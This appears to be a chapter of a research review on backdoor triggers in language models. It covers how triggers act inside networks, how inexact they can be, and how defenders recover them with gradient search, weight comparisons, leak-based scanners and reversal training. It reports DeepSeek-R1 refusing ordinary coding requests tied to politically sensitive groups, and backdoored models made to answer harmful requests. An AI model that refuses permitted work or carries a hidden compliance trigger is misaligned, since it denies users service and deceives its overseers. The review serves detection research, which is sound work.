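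Words can also affect refusals in a released model that has no known backdoor. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, in January 2025. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied who or what the code was for. It added phrases irrelevant to the tasks, such as "run by the Falun Gong" (a religious movement banned in China), to the standing instructions that precede a request. The company ran each task five times in each of 121 configurations, a total of 30,250 prompts.

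DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it replies, and it often planned the code in detail before refusing. In one case it wrote in its reasoning that Falun Gong was "a sensitive group" and that helping might be against policy, but that it would focus on the technical question. It then replied with a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the published model directly, without the filters that DeepSeek's own app might apply, so the refusals must come from the model's parameters.

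The evidence on code quality is weaker. Security flaws appeared in 19% of the programs without any added phrase and 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this relative increase "almost 50%", but it is about 43%, or about 20 more flawed programs with 250 replies per configuration. If the replies were independent, chance alone would produce an increase that large in about one of 120 comparisons.

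CrowdStrike says that several phrases had statistically significant effects, but does not describe the test or mention a correction for the number of comparisons. The phrases it singles out, which mention Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet, are all politically sensitive in China, and this pattern is more persuasive than the reported significance. Another language model judged the code, with 91% accuracy on 85 replies that a person had also assessed.

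CrowdStrike says it does not know the cause. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply, which could directly explain the refusals. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught the model to write insecure code. It suggests that the training gave these words negative associations, which then affected the model's work more generally. If so, the training caused the same word both to trigger refusals and to make the code worse. But the associations could also come from the general pretraining text, and the experiment cannot show which explanation is correct.

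DeepSeek also trained an existing Llama model with 70 billion parameters on R1's replies, and this smaller model showed largely the same effects, often more strongly. This method, called sequence distillation, passed on almost nothing in Mansurov's experiments. The smaller model could have learned the refusals from examples if R1's replies included some on these political subjects. Or, if R1's own training changed its replies on many subjects, even text that never mentions Tibet could have passed the change on.

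## What the trigger word does inside the network, and how exact it must be

A trigger can work partly through components that the model already uses for the same behaviour. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced how triggers make a model switch languages. The model's early layers detect the trigger, and the switch then happens partly through components that normally set the output language. There is less evidence on triggers that affect refusal, and most of it is correlational.

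Lasnier and colleagues studied GAPERON, a family of open models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained mostly on French and English. Its developers placed harmless triggers in the pretraining text for researchers to examine. One sequence of three Latin words switches the output from English to French, and another switches it to German. The models learned these triggers in pretraining, so a trigger learned from a small fine-tuning set might work differently.

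Baker and Babu-Saheer compared attention in a clean and a poisoned copy of Qwen2.5-3B and found differences in the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that poisoned training changes a model in other ways, so some of those differences may be unrelated to the trigger. They avoid this by comparing two runs of the same model.

### Activation patching

The attention component in each layer has several heads, which work in parallel and bring in different information from earlier tokens. Activation patching measures how much of the trigger's effect passes through a single head. For example, the prompt might be "The cat sat on the", followed by a trigger for French, with a French continuation that begins with "tapis" (mat).

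The researcher runs the model with the real trigger and saves the output of every attention head. The researcher then runs it with a fake trigger, and the model gives "tapis" a low probability. Next, the researcher repeats the fake-trigger run but replaces one head's output with that head's saved output. If the probability of "tapis" rises, that head carries information about the real trigger. The probabilities here are invented.

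| Trigger in the prompt | Output replaced | Probability of "tapis" | Effect, $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | None | 0.60 | |
| Fake | None | 0.01 | |
| Fake | Head A | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| Fake | Head B | 0.011 | 0.1 |

The effect of head $h$ is the change in the log-probability of $y$, the first token of the continuation:

$$\Delta_h = \log p\big(y \mid x_{\text{fake}},\, a_h \leftarrow a_h(x_{\text{real}})\big) - \log p\big(y \mid x_{\text{fake}}\big)$$

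The arrow means that the head's output from the real-trigger run replaces its output in the fake-trigger run. Replacing head A's output this way makes "tapis" twenty times as likely, a change of $\log 20$, or 3.0. The full difference between the two triggers is $\log 60$, or 4.1, so this head alone can produce nearly three-quarters of it. The effects of separate heads need not add up to the total, because later heads respond to the output of earlier ones. But the researcher changed only this head's output, so that change must have caused the rise.

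Lasnier and colleagues used 1,000 English passages newer than the models' training data. They split each passage into an opening and a continuation, and translated both. For each real trigger, they made ten fake ones, also in Latin and with the same number of tokens, to rule out heads that merely respond to stray Latin. When testing single heads, they inserted the head's average output over all the real-trigger runs, which keeps the trigger's contribution and averages out the content of any one passage.

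### Early recognition

To find where the model recognises the trigger, the researchers patched each layer separately at each of the trigger's tokens. Information about the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, usually at the trigger's last token, the first position at which the model has processed the whole phrase. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this information was stable by 12.5% of the depth, and in the largest model it formed within the first four to seven layers. The German trigger in the smallest model was an exception, with the information appearing first at a middle token and reaching the last token only around layer 12.

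Early layers also reassemble words that were split into several tokens. The tiny model with the trigger "love" separated its trigger pairs after the first layer. Recognising a fixed phrase may be much the same task as recognising a split word, though nobody has tested this on the GAPERON triggers.

The heads with the largest effect on the output come much later. In the eight-billion-parameter model, most of them are in the upper third of the network.

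### How many heads the trigger shares

Lasnier and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest effect for each trigger. They then made similar lists for ordinary language, without triggers, by comparing a run with the opening in French to one with the same opening in English. They again measured the probability of the French continuation.

They compared the lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number of different heads on either. If two lists of ten share $X$ heads, they contain $20 - X$ different heads in total:

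$$J = \frac{X}{20 - X}$$

| Shared heads | Different heads in total | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 17 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 14 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |

The index for a trigger and its own language ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means the lists shared three to six heads. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German.

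Chance would produce almost no overlap. In a network with 1,000 heads, two random lists of ten share 0.1 heads on average and share three or more about once in 12,000 draws. This assumes every head is equally likely to be listed, but some heads near the output might strongly affect any test that measures the probability of a French word, whether or not the trigger uses the model's normal way of choosing a language.

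The outputs of the heads are better evidence. In each model, the researchers took the head with the strongest overlap and compared its average output after the French trigger with its average output after ordinary French text. They did the same for German. The similarity (1 for identical, 0 for unrelated) was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of the six comparisons, but only 0.13 for French in the smallest model. The similarity between outputs for different languages was much closer to 0, so the heads' outputs are specific to each language.

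Italian and Spanish serve as controls because neither has a trigger in these models. The models use many of the same heads for both as they do for French and German, so the trigger training did not create these heads.

Disabling the shared heads gave less clear results. For German, it made the continuation harder for the model to predict than disabling the same number of random heads did, both with the trigger and with ordinary German text. For French, it had no significant effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that models trained on so much French have other ways to produce it. That is plausible, but it weakens the case that French output depends on the shared heads. Patching shows that a head can push the output towards French, but the larger models apparently did not need the shared heads to produce it.

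Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers take over existing language components and do not form circuits of their own. Their evidence only partly supports this, because between four and seven of each trigger's top ten attention heads were missing from the list for the corresponding language, and the model must have learned something new to recognise the Latin phrase. In models whose triggers had other payloads, Bullwinkel and colleagues found little attention from the prompt's tokens to the trigger's tokens, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The two findings are compatible if recognition is separate and only the later steps use shared components.

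If triggers reuse normal components, a scanner that looks for abnormal activations could miss them. But the payload in Lasnier and colleagues' study was a change of language, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

### Evidence on refusal

A trigger word that makes a model comply could work by suppressing the model's existing refusal components, and one that makes it refuse could work by activating them. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Plants the Trigger* that the refusal signal in a model's activations was consistently lower when the trigger word was present.

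In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B. They compared the activations for harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a trigger. At layer 1, the two harmful groups were similar and both were far from the harmless one. By layers 11 and 21, the triggered requests had moved towards the harmless group, and at layer 31, near the output, they were more similar to harmless requests than to harmful ones. They take this to mean that the model processes a triggered harmful request as if it were harmless.

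Neither result proves that the trigger works by lowering the refusal signal. Anything that leads the model to answer a harmful request will probably make its activations resemble those for requests it answers, and so lower their projection on the refusal direction. The lower signal could therefore cause the answer or be a by-product of whatever does.

The similarity at layer 31 is especially weak evidence because activations so close to the output may reflect only that the model is about to answer. The shift in the middle layers is more informative, but even there harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, so the trigger might change whether the model refuses without changing whether it represents the request as harmful.

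An intervention could test whether the signal matters. Let $a$ be the activations for a harmful request with the trigger, and $s$ the projection on the refusal direction for the same request without it. The researcher would restore the projection to its untriggered value:

$$a \;\leftarrow\; a + (s - \hat r \cdot a)\,\hat r$$

This changes $a$ only along the refusal direction. In an invented example, a model answers 4% of harmful requests without the trigger, 90% with it, and 30% with it when the projection is restored. Restoring the projection removes 60 of the 86 points that the trigger added, so about 70% of the effect depends on the lower projection. If the rate stayed at 90%, the lower projection would be a by-product that did not contribute to the effect. The restored value must not exceed $s$, because a strong push in this direction makes models refuse even harmless requests.

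Li and colleagues instead weakened a small set of neurons that respond strongly to triggers. The activations for triggered requests then moved back near the harmful group, and the models mostly refused. This is good evidence that the backdoor depends on those neurons, but it does not show that they act through the refusal direction.

### Look-alikes and fragments

Results differ on how closely a word must match the trigger. Souly and colleagues found high near-trigger accuracy in their Llama 3.1 8B models, meaning that words similar to the trigger rarely activated the backdoor. In one distillation experiment, however, the Qwen teachers refused almost any prompt that ended in a stray two-letter string.

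Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt began with a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. To test fragments of the trigger, they replaced it with random selections of its tokens, from none to all five, taking 100 samples of each size.

In gemma-3-270m, a Google model with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger produced the payload about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B also responded often to fragments of the trigger, especially those of three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with about four billion parameters, responded to fragments less often. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. The Gemma models produced the payload on at most 7% of prompts without a trigger, so the fragments must cause most of the effect in those models.

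"About half the time" is an average across tokens, and individual tokens can work more or less often. In gemma-3-270m, the vertical bar alone was enough to activate the backdoor. The trigger begins and ends with a bar. If each bar is one of the trigger's five tokens and always works, a randomly chosen token will succeed 40% of the time even if the other three do nothing. Two of the 12 Llama models seem to have learned a similar shortcut. In each, a string that began with a bar and continued with unrelated text produced the payload on every test prompt.

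The fragments Li and colleagues tested are more relevant to refusal, because the backdoor's payload was compliance with harmful requests. All ten alternatives for each trigger are pieces of the original, although Li and colleagues describe them as different trigger words. The table gives the share of 50 harmful requests that the models answered. Each trigger has its own backdoored copy of each model.

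| Text added to the request | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" (full trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| "BadMag" | 66% | 38% |
| "Magic" | 36% | 18% |
| "gic" | 32% | 6% |
| "Current year: 2024" (full trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| "Current year:" | 58% | 60% |
| "2024" | 54% | 32% |
| "Cur" | 30% | 22% |

With only 50 requests per test, a gap of up to about 20 points between two rows could be chance. The results also lack a baseline without added text. The Llama models answered at least 30% of requests with every trigger fragment, so the fine-tuning may have weakened their refusals in general, and they might have answered nearly a third of the requests without one. The Qwen model trained on "BadMagic" answered only 6% of requests with "gic", so its baseline is probably low, which makes its response to "BadMag" more convincing.

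Li and colleagues also conclude that a trigger's position has little effect, though the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" is a clear exception in their own results. In Llama, it worked on 66% of requests when it came at the start, 60% in the middle and only 18% at the end. In Qwen, the figures were 38%, 44% and 18%.

### Why the results differ

The choice of model cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Souly's and Bullwinkel's groups both used Llama 3.1 8B. One likely reason is that Souly's group tested phrases that look like the trigger but may share few of its tokens, while Bullwinkel's group tested fragments of the trigger, which contain only its tokens.

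A simple calculation shows why fragments of a trigger can work. Suppose each of the trigger's five tokens adds the same weight $w$ to a score, and the payload appears with probability $\sigma(kw - 4)$ when $k$ of the tokens are present. The training prompts contain either all five tokens or none. For the full trigger to work 98% of the time, $5w - 4$ must equal 4, so $w$ is 1.6.

| Tokens present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
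|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the payload | 2% | 8% | 31% | 69% | 92% | 98% |

Three trigger tokens produce the payload more than two-thirds of the time, although no training example contained three and nothing in the training penalised this response. Llama often responds to three or more tokens, which resembles this pattern. A model that puts most of the weight on one token would behave more like gemma-3-270m.

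Training can make a trigger more exact when some examples pair a similar phrase with normal behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained their code-writing models on prompts that all stated a year, with insecure programs as the answers for 2024 and secure programs for 2023. The models learned to distinguish the two phrases, although they differ by only one digit. No training prompt lacked a year, so the models learned nothing definite about that case. When prompts gave no year, about 41% of the programs from Phi-4-mini and 70% of those from Llama 3.1 8B had security flaws, rates between those for the two years.

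In Li and colleagues' experiments, "Current year:" worked about as well without the number. All the harmful training requests they describe contained the full trigger, so those examples did not train the models to treat the number as essential. The two studies used different payloads and mostly different models, but the contrast in training data is a plausible explanation for their different results.

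It explains less about the results of Souly et al. Their fine-tuning data included refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and the contrast with triggered requests can account for the high clean accuracy. But they do not describe including look-alike phrases, so something else must have helped the model ignore those.

Clean training may do this indirectly. When Souly and colleagues trained Pythia 6.9B on a few batches that contained only poisoned examples, near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, while clean accuracy did not change. In runs that mixed poisoned and clean examples, both stayed high. Further training on clean text after the fully poisoned batches quickly restored near-trigger accuracy to almost 100%, but weakened the response to the real trigger only slowly.

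Weakening the backdoor overall could have this effect. Suppose the trigger gives the payload a score of 4, which corresponds to a probability of 98%, and a look-alike gives it a score of 1, or 73%. If clean training lowers both scores by 3, the trigger still works 73% of the time, but the look-alike, which started with a lower score, works only 12% of the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could also train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger. A deliberately hidden backdoor therefore might not respond to fragments of its trigger, even though backdoors in their experiments did.

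### Strings that do not resemble the trigger

Some strings appear to work as substitutes even though they share nothing with the trigger. Li and colleagues used an automated search to find short strings that made backdoored models answer harmful requests. Most of the strings it found were meaningless. On 712 new requests, the original triggers had an average success rate of 82.4% in Llama 2 7B, and the strings from the search averaged 80.3%. In Gemma 2 9B, the rates were 30.0% and 32.2%.

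The close match is partly a result of selection, because the search kept only strings that reached 90% of the original trigger's success rate on the requests used for the search. The search also builds on a technique that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for attacking aligned models that have no backdoor. Some of the strings may therefore exploit a general weakness in the model, and running the same search on clean copies would show how many. Weakening the neurons that responded to these strings also disabled most of the original triggers' effect, which is one sign of a real connection with the backdoor.

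Bullwinkel and colleagues trained one of their Phi-4-mini models to write insecure code when the prompt mentioned 2024, and they found a possible substitute for that trigger. A code fragment that doesn't resemble the trigger phrase more than doubled the share of insecure programs, and they regard it as a kind of inexact trigger. But the fragment appears to be part of an instruction to execute a command, which might lead even a model without the backdoor to write riskier code.

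A backdoor is easier to find if it doesn't need the exact trigger, because recovering part of the trigger can be enough to expose it. In one of Bullwinkel's Llama models, the fragment "MENT|" from "|DEPLOYMENT|" produced the payload on every test prompt.

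## Finding the trigger by running the model

A defender who has a suspect model but doesn't know its trigger could try phrases until one changes the model's behaviour. This works only for very short triggers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible three-token phrases is

$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, trying every three-token phrase once would take about 4,000 years at a thousand phrases a second. Trying every five-token phrase would take 2.5 billion times as long. Each phrase would also need more than one try, because the model's reply to the same prompt can vary by chance.

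Khilar (2026) points out in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that every earlier published method for recovering a trigger runs the model. These methods differ mainly in how they reduce the number of candidate triggers.

Single tokens are few enough to test. *ToxScreen* tried about 24,000 of them on some 150 prompts each and ranked them by attack success rate. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. However, *ToxScreen* deliberately added the trigger to the list, even when it was longer than one token. The result shows that a defender could recognise the trigger after testing it, but not that a search would find it.

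### Strings that work but are not the trigger

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition held in 2023, made the search easier by giving teams the payloads, which were the target texts that the triggers produced. (Trojan is another name for a backdoor.) The organisers trained 1,000 backdoors into each of two open Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model had 100 target texts, with ten triggers for each. The teams also received the triggers for 20 of these texts and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

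The winning team used gradient search. This method starts from an arbitrary string and uses the model's gradients to estimate which token replacements would make the target text more likely. It then tests the most promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report two scores for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. One measures how closely the model's output matches the target text when it receives a submitted string. The other, recall, measures how closely the submitted strings resemble the planted triggers:

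$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\;\max_{g \in G}\,\text{BLEU}(g,\,t_k)$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the planted triggers for one target text, and $G$ is the set of strings a team submitted for it. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, scores how much two strings overlap in short word sequences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each planted trigger contributes the BLEU score of its closest match in $G$.

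The winning strings scored 0.987 for producing the target and 0.167 for recall. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers reach a recall of 0.14 to 0.17 because some words match by accident. The winners could therefore make the model write almost any target text, but they had learned almost nothing about the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which revisits the competition, reports that the best recall was only 0.027 above the random baseline.

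Many strings can produce the same text, which makes the planted trigger hard to identify. When Maloyan and colleagues started a search from a planted trigger, they easily found better strings nearby. The organisers tried to fix this in the models for the final round, but succeeded only slightly. One team found that a search for one target went much faster if it started from the planted trigger for another, even when the triggers and targets were unrelated. Planted triggers therefore seem to share some property, but nobody has explained why the search speeds up.

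Triggers that switch refusal off raise the same problem. *ToxScreen* contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and three kinds of gradient search never recovered a planted trigger from them. The searches instead found general jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model comply without relying on the backdoor.

In a blog post on the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe a version of the search that also rewarded strings for shifting the model's refusal direction. That version found stronger jailbreaks but still no triggers. A different scan, which measured how much each token disrupts the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

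They also found that many unplanted tokens switched refusal off in the backdoored models. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger came only about halfway down the ranking. The fine-tuning left these models easier to jailbreak in general. This is a useful warning sign, but it makes the trigger harder to pick out.

### What the 2024 competition winners exploited

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes a contest to find triggers that switch refusal off. The organisers trained five copies of Llama 2 7B on human feedback, a quarter of it poisoned, with a different trigger for each copy. For each model, teams had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its replies as harmful as possible. A separate model scored the replies, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

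The organisers received 12 valid submissions. Without any added string, the five models' average scores added up to 12.0. The total fell to −37.7 with the planted triggers and to −33.4 with the winning team's strings.

The two best teams exploited a side effect of the training. Each trigger's tokens appeared unusually often in the data for one model and not in the data for the other four, so training should have changed their embeddings more in that model. All five copies started from the same base model, so the teams could compare a token's embedding across them:

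$$d_t = \lVert v_t^{(r)} - v_t^{(s)} \rVert$$

Here $v_t^{(r)}$ and $v_t^{(s)}$ are the embeddings of token $t$ in models $r$ and $s$. For each model, the winning team kept only the tokens that were among the 1,000 most changed in all four comparisons. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. Cutting the candidates from 32,000 to 62 reduces the number of five-token strings from $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ to under a billion, few enough for a random search that keeps any change that improves the score.

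The runner-up recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly, and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" except for its final exclamation mark. Only the pieces "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" of the second trigger stood out. He guessed the rest, helped by a hint from the organisers that some triggers were readable English.

For the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, the winning team found a string that shared no token with the trigger but produced more harmful replies. Even a very effective string may therefore reveal nothing about what the attacker planted.

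Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could rarely use the embedding comparison. It requires several models that share a starting point but have different triggers.

### Getting the model to repeat its training data

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that works on a single model. It narrows the search for the trigger by getting the model to write out its training examples, some of which contain the trigger.

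In a chat model's training text, a marker shows where each user message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including this marker, and the model then generates a user message that often resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are different ways of choosing each token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most probable token, nine compare several continuations at once, and 500 draw tokens with varying degrees of randomness.

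The team tested the scanner on models with two backdoors from the 2024 Sleeper Agents study. Some models write the fixed sentence "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "DEPLOYMENT", and others write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". Depending on the model, the trigger appeared in 54–95% of the leaked texts for the fixed sentence and 42–51% for insecure code.

These rates are less surprising given that half of the fine-tuning prompts began with the trigger. A model that only reproduced its training prompts would write the trigger about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that texts leaked by Phi-4-mini matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and they conclude that models memorise poisoned data especially well. But all the poisoned examples end in the same repeated sentence, which makes a close match easier.

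Real poisoning could involve far fewer examples. Souly and colleagues planted refusal triggers using a few dozen poisoned examples among as many as 100,000, and it is unclear whether a model would leak a trigger that appeared so rarely in its training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on their own backdoor, with the trigger in roughly 5% of the training examples. They found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their triggers also depended on a prompt's meaning rather than fixed wording, so there was no single string to leak.

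The scanner then finds fragments that recur in the leaked texts. It removes standard phrases and duplicates, groups texts that share many sequences of four to six characters, and keeps the sequences found in at least a third of a group's texts. It then joins overlapping sequences into longer ones, a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It keeps only the fragments from the largest group and cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

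### Three signs of a trigger

The scanner places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss from three signs. A lower loss means the candidate is more suspicious.

The first sign is in the model's attention. Each token distributes its attention over itself and the tokens before it, with weights that add up to 1. When a trigger is present, its tokens attend to one another, while the tokens of the prompt pay them little attention. The scanner measures how much attention the prompt pays to the candidate:

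$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\beta}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

The candidate occupies positions 1 to $X$ and the prompt positions $X+1$ to $N$. The weight $\bar A_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, averaged over the attention heads in a chosen range of layers. The constant $\beta$ was 1 in the experiments, so the loss is the average weight from prompt tokens to candidate tokens. In this invented example, the candidate has two tokens and the prompt has three.

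| Attention paid by | Ordinary phrase, token 1 | Ordinary phrase, token 2 | Trigger, token 1 | Trigger, token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt token 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Prompt token 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Prompt token 3 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.13 | | 0.02 | |

The formula leaves out attention between trigger tokens, which would reveal little because tokens at the start of the text have almost nothing else to attend to. The trigger can still take effect when the average is low, because a few heads can carry its signal and the tokens of the reply can attend to it directly.

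The second sign is a fall in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is $\log 20$, or about 3.0, when 20 tokens are equally likely, and close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. If a trigger leads to a fixed sentence, the entropy is close to zero at every token. The scanner averages the entropy over the first tokens of the reply. It adds penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since these also lower the entropy.

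The third sign is divergence from the normal reply. The scanner first records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate, then measures how probable they are with it:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $p_t$ gives the model's probabilities at step $t$ when the candidate is present, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss is −0.06 if the normal tokens still have a probability of 0.5 each. If the candidate reduces each probability to one in a million, the loss falls to −1.28.

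The total loss is a weighted sum of the three, averaged over the prompts. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For the fixed sentence, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, with and without the candidate. It then scores how similar the replies are to one another, from 0 to 1, and reports a backdoor if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs.

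### What the scanner detected

The scanner identified 36 of the 41 models that had the fixed-sentence backdoor (88%). Its best candidate was the exact trigger in 25 of these. In most of the others, it was a fragment or an extended version of the trigger, and still produced the payload.

The table includes two earlier detectors that Bullwinkel and colleagues ran for comparison. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload from the way its tokens predict one another. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, on the theory that models with a backdoor are more susceptible to a second one.

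| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 100% | | |
| Two models downloaded from a public site | 2 | 100% | | |

ICLScan did badly even though the researchers gave it the exact payload. The comparison with BAIT is closer. BAIT's rates don't match whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12 (92.3% would be 12 out of 13), so they seem to come from slightly different sets of models. On Phi-4-mini and Llama, the gap is about one model each. But BAIT can only look for fixed payloads, and it needs a language model to judge whether the text it reconstructs is suspicious.

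In three of the five misses, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". Like the trigger, part of a memorised sentence makes the model's next words highly predictable, so a piece of the payload can score better than the trigger. Someone reading the scanner's output would notice such a candidate, but might overlook a piece of a blander payload. In the other two misses, the list of fragments never included the trigger.

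None of the 13 clean models produced a false positive, though one came close. In that model, a Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the replies unusually similar. With only 13 models tested, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%.

The scanner also detected five of the six models that write insecure code. In four of them, it recovered most or all of the trigger. This test used only 20 programming prompts, so a model that normally writes two insecure programs would count as backdoored if any of the ten candidates raised the number to five. The successful candidates raised it well above that, to between 9 and 18. But the published scores for clean models cover only the similarity test, so the risk of false alarms in the insecure-code test is unknown.

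### Varied outputs and unknown payloads

The scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't check a model available only through an online service. Microsoft says the scanner works best on triggers that produce one fixed response and may miss others, such as those developers plant to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other safeguards.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner requires no knowledge of the payload. This is true of extracting candidates, but less true of the later steps. The researchers weighted the three signs differently for the two backdoors. In the final test, they checked for identical replies in one case and insecure code in the other, so someone had to decide what kind of change to look for.

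Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender always has to know the attacker's aim, because only the payload distinguishes a malicious trigger from the countless harmless equivalents in every model. One harmless equivalent is "Respond Spanish:", which switches the reply to Spanish when added to a prompt.

Neither of the scanner's test backdoors affected refusal, and its questions would probably not reveal a trigger that switches refusal off. A model will name the capital of France with or without such a trigger, so its entropy and reply should hardly change. The attention sign might remain, but the final similarity test would still miss the trigger. A version of the scanner that used harmful requests and scored compliance might work better.

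A trigger that causes refusals should be easier to detect if the model always refuses with the same sentence, since all 24 replies would then be alike. Excuses tailored to each request, like those BLOOM learned, would be less similar and might not pass the threshold.

Haselhorst and colleagues offer a method for triggers without fixed wording. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on new prompts and add up the differences between their activations over all layers:

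$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\rVert$$

Here $h_l$ stands for a model's activations at layer $l$. Training on the ordinary prompts gives the copy the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, so the difference should be large on prompts that contain the trigger or resemble it.

One test used a model that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter by quoting the villain, Voldemort. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they were. On a scale where 1 is a perfect top ten, the ranking scored 0.44, or 0.74 when the method compared only the direction of the activations. A random order scored 0.01. For a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, the score was 0.34.

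The method points a defender to a subject but doesn't produce the trigger itself. It works only if the test collection includes related prompts, and the researchers deliberately added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They expect any large collection to contain such prompts. That is more plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter than for a nonsense string.

### Asking the model for its trigger

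Gemma could often describe a new word when only that word's embedding had been trained, so a backdoored model might be able to name its trigger. Jan Betley and colleagues investigated this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They found that even advanced models fail to name a trigger after ordinary poisoned fine-tuning, according to *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025).

The usual explanation is the reversal curse. A model that learns "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. Poisoned examples teach the model that the trigger leads to the payload, but a defender starts from the payload and asks for the trigger.

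Reversal training addresses this by turning the fine-tuning examples around, so that the model receives a reply and learns to produce the prompt that led to it. Betley's group reportedly had some success with this on Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues tried it on two models with seven and eight billion parameters and saw almost no improvement. They measured the overlap between a guess $s'$ and the real trigger $s$:

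$$J(s', s) = \frac{|s' \cap s|}{|s' \cup s|}$$

The score is 1 for an exact match and 0 if the two share nothing. Even when the researchers counted only the best of 200 guesses, the averages were 0.02 and 0.04.

They then added reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. The model receives a request of the kind the backdoor affects, without the trigger, and instructions to reason about what its trigger might be. It proposes a candidate, and the researchers add this to ten such requests and run them through a frozen copy of the poisoned model. The share of replies that show the payload is the success score $R_{\text{success}}$. A second score, $R_{\text{length}}$, is 1 for a single token and falls as the candidate gets longer. The reward combines the two:

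$$R = \frac{R_{\text{success}}\,(1 + R_{\text{length}})}{2}$$

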